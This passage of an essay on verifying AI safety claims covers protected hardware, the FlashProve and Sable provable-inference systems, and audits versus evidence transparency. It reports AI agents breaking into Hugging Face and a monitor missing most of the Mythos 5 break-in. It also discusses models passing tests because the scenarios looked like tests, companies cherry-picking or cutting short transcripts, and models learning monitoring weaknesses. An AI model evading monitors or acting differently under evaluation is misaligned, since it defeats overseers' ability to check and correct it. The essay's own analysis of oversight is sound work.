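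Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have tested an arrangement like this on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. The test is encouraging but falls far short of a full safety evaluation of a frontier model.

The method also depends on the chip maker and on everything around the protected machine. In a recent security campaign, researchers planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. Afterwards, the service OpenRouter disconnected three providers. Miller says one was apparently Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware. This doesn't show that the hardware failed, since secrets can leak before they reach the machine, but that may not reassure customers who were relying on the hardware.

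### Proving which model answered

When an evaluator tests a model through a company's interface, nothing proves that customers get the same model. The company could give the evaluator a better-behaved version, or switch customers to a cheaper one later. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a possible solution that Anthropic developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

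With FlashProve, a company first computes and publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. This resembles a sealed prediction, except that the company never has to reveal what it sealed. For each reply, the company produces a cryptographic proof that a model with that fingerprint computed it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without learning the weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how the prototype performed on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The fingerprint took about 39 minutes to make and could be used for roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words) per second. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Proving a reply took about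 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

No company will prove every reply at that price, but it wouldn't have to. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve works on replies after the model has written them. Customers could therefore pick some replies at random and demand proofs. Proving one reply in every thousand would add only about 7% to the company's computing bill. If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, 500 random checks would have about a 99% chance of catching it.

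FlashProve's other limits matter more for safety testing. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and the record of an AI agent working on a long task can be far longer. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but less strictly.

FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices models normally make between likely tokens, and a reply that a company cuts short still passes as complete. In a safety test, a company could therefore generate several replies and submit the best-behaved one, or end a transcript just before the model did something wrong.

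The model FlashProve proves also differs from the one a company would normally run. Ordinary models use decimal arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different hardware, so FlashProve replaces it with exact whole-number arithmetic. The whole-number version predicted a different most likely next token from the ordinary model 6.8% of the time on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

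Solberg built a competing system, Sable, and so has a reason to emphasise these faults. Sable proves whole replies, including the random choices, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are much larger, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore isn't yet suitable for companies that keep their weights secret, whose claims are the hardest to check.

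A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover safeguards outside them. If separate filters are the only difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, the two products would have the same fingerprint, and a proof based on it couldn't show a customer that the filters were on.

Anthropic's researchers have used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the working code all match. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that the researchers describe the system as intermediate progress, and that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

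### A genuine result from the wrong test

Suppose Anthropic had used all three tools for its sandbox figure. It would have sealed the grading rule in advance, let an outsider run the scenarios on a protected machine, and proved that the transcripts came from the model it sells. Readers could then be confident that 3.1% was the real result of the test.

Proof that a test result is genuine wouldn't show whether the test measured safety. The model might have behaved well because the scenarios looked like tests or were too easy. Anthropic's tests gave no warning of the 2026 break-ins, and proving that every result was genuine would not have changed that.

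Readers also wouldn't know what Anthropic had left out. If a company runs two tests and proves the result of one, readers can't tell from the proof that the other was run. To find missing results, someone has to look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the company's total computing use with the work it has disclosed, sampling its logs at random, and paying employees who reveal something hidden. They intend these measures mainly for their highest levels of audit, which don't exist yet.

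The tools are also weakest against the companies outsiders have most reason to doubt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people use finished models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but their readiness ratings assume that whoever runs the model cooperates, and a company that wants to deceive people will cooperate only where it has nothing to hide.

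### Publishing the evidence instead

Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing safety claims, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Without such a method, a claim of low risk is too vague for any finding to confirm or refute. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor could confirm every claim and still miss a serious danger.

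She argued in September 2026 that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they could. She calls this evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

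Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. METR explained its methods but didn't publish its code or the prompts it gave its AI tools. Cotra still believes that a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. That is a good standard for a report to meet, although she is judging her own employer's work.

Published evidence would help AI companies learn from one another, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately. It would also bring in scientists who have less to gain from fast progress than company staff do. Finally, it would expose evaluators who were careless or too friendly to the companies. This may be the most useful effect for outsiders, who now have to guess how METR would treat a company whose models it thought very dangerous.

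Supporters of audits can reply that many claims are already precise enough to check. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an auditor could have checked the company's logs to see whether its monitors were running during its tests, without any progress in the science of alignment. Brundage and colleagues also argue that publication can't replace audits, because some details should stay secret and many others need an expert to interpret them.

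There is also a decent argument for demanding safety cases now. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Writing one forces a company to turn a vague claim into more definite ones. Because Anthropic had written down its reasoning in its February risk report, METR was able to object that the report concentrated too much on full automation. The danger is that companies will learn to write arguments that pass review, and that regulators will approve a format before anyone knows what it should contain.

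The two sides differ mainly about what a small number of skilled evaluators should do first. Cotra considers audits and reviews of safety cases valuable, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to design their own tests as well as check the company's. The case for auditing claims about procedures now is strong. But Cotra is probably right about overall risk ratings, because an auditor's certificate would make an uncertain judgement look like an established fact.

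### Helping rivals and attackers

The usual objection to publishing evidence is that competitors and criminals will read it. Competitors are the greatest concern when the evidence is about speeding up AI research, and the least when it is about alignment methods, which Cotra wants companies to copy from one another. Evidence about speeding up AI research filled much of METR's November assessment and kept it far short of Cotra's standard.

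Attackers are a bigger worry when the evidence concerns weaknesses in monitoring. A future model could also learn about those weaknesses if its training data includes a description of them. Companies can often deal with this by waiting to publish until the weakness is fixed, as security researchers do. Anthropic, for example, added another monitor before it disclosed how little of the Mythos 5 break-in an existing monitor had flagged.

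A company that publishes alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, but if its rivals have to publish too, it gets their evidence in return. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an extreme version of this, proposed by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Under the proposed agreement between the United States and China, everyone could see roughly anything that any AI researcher could see, and anyone could run the same experiments. Companies won't do that voluntarily, but a law could require all of them to publish less sensitive details, such as the number of runs in a safety test and the rule for grading them.

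Some companies may also have exaggerated how much they need to hide. In November OpenAI released data on how well its successive models predict text, which reveals something about the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz called it "an excellent sign".
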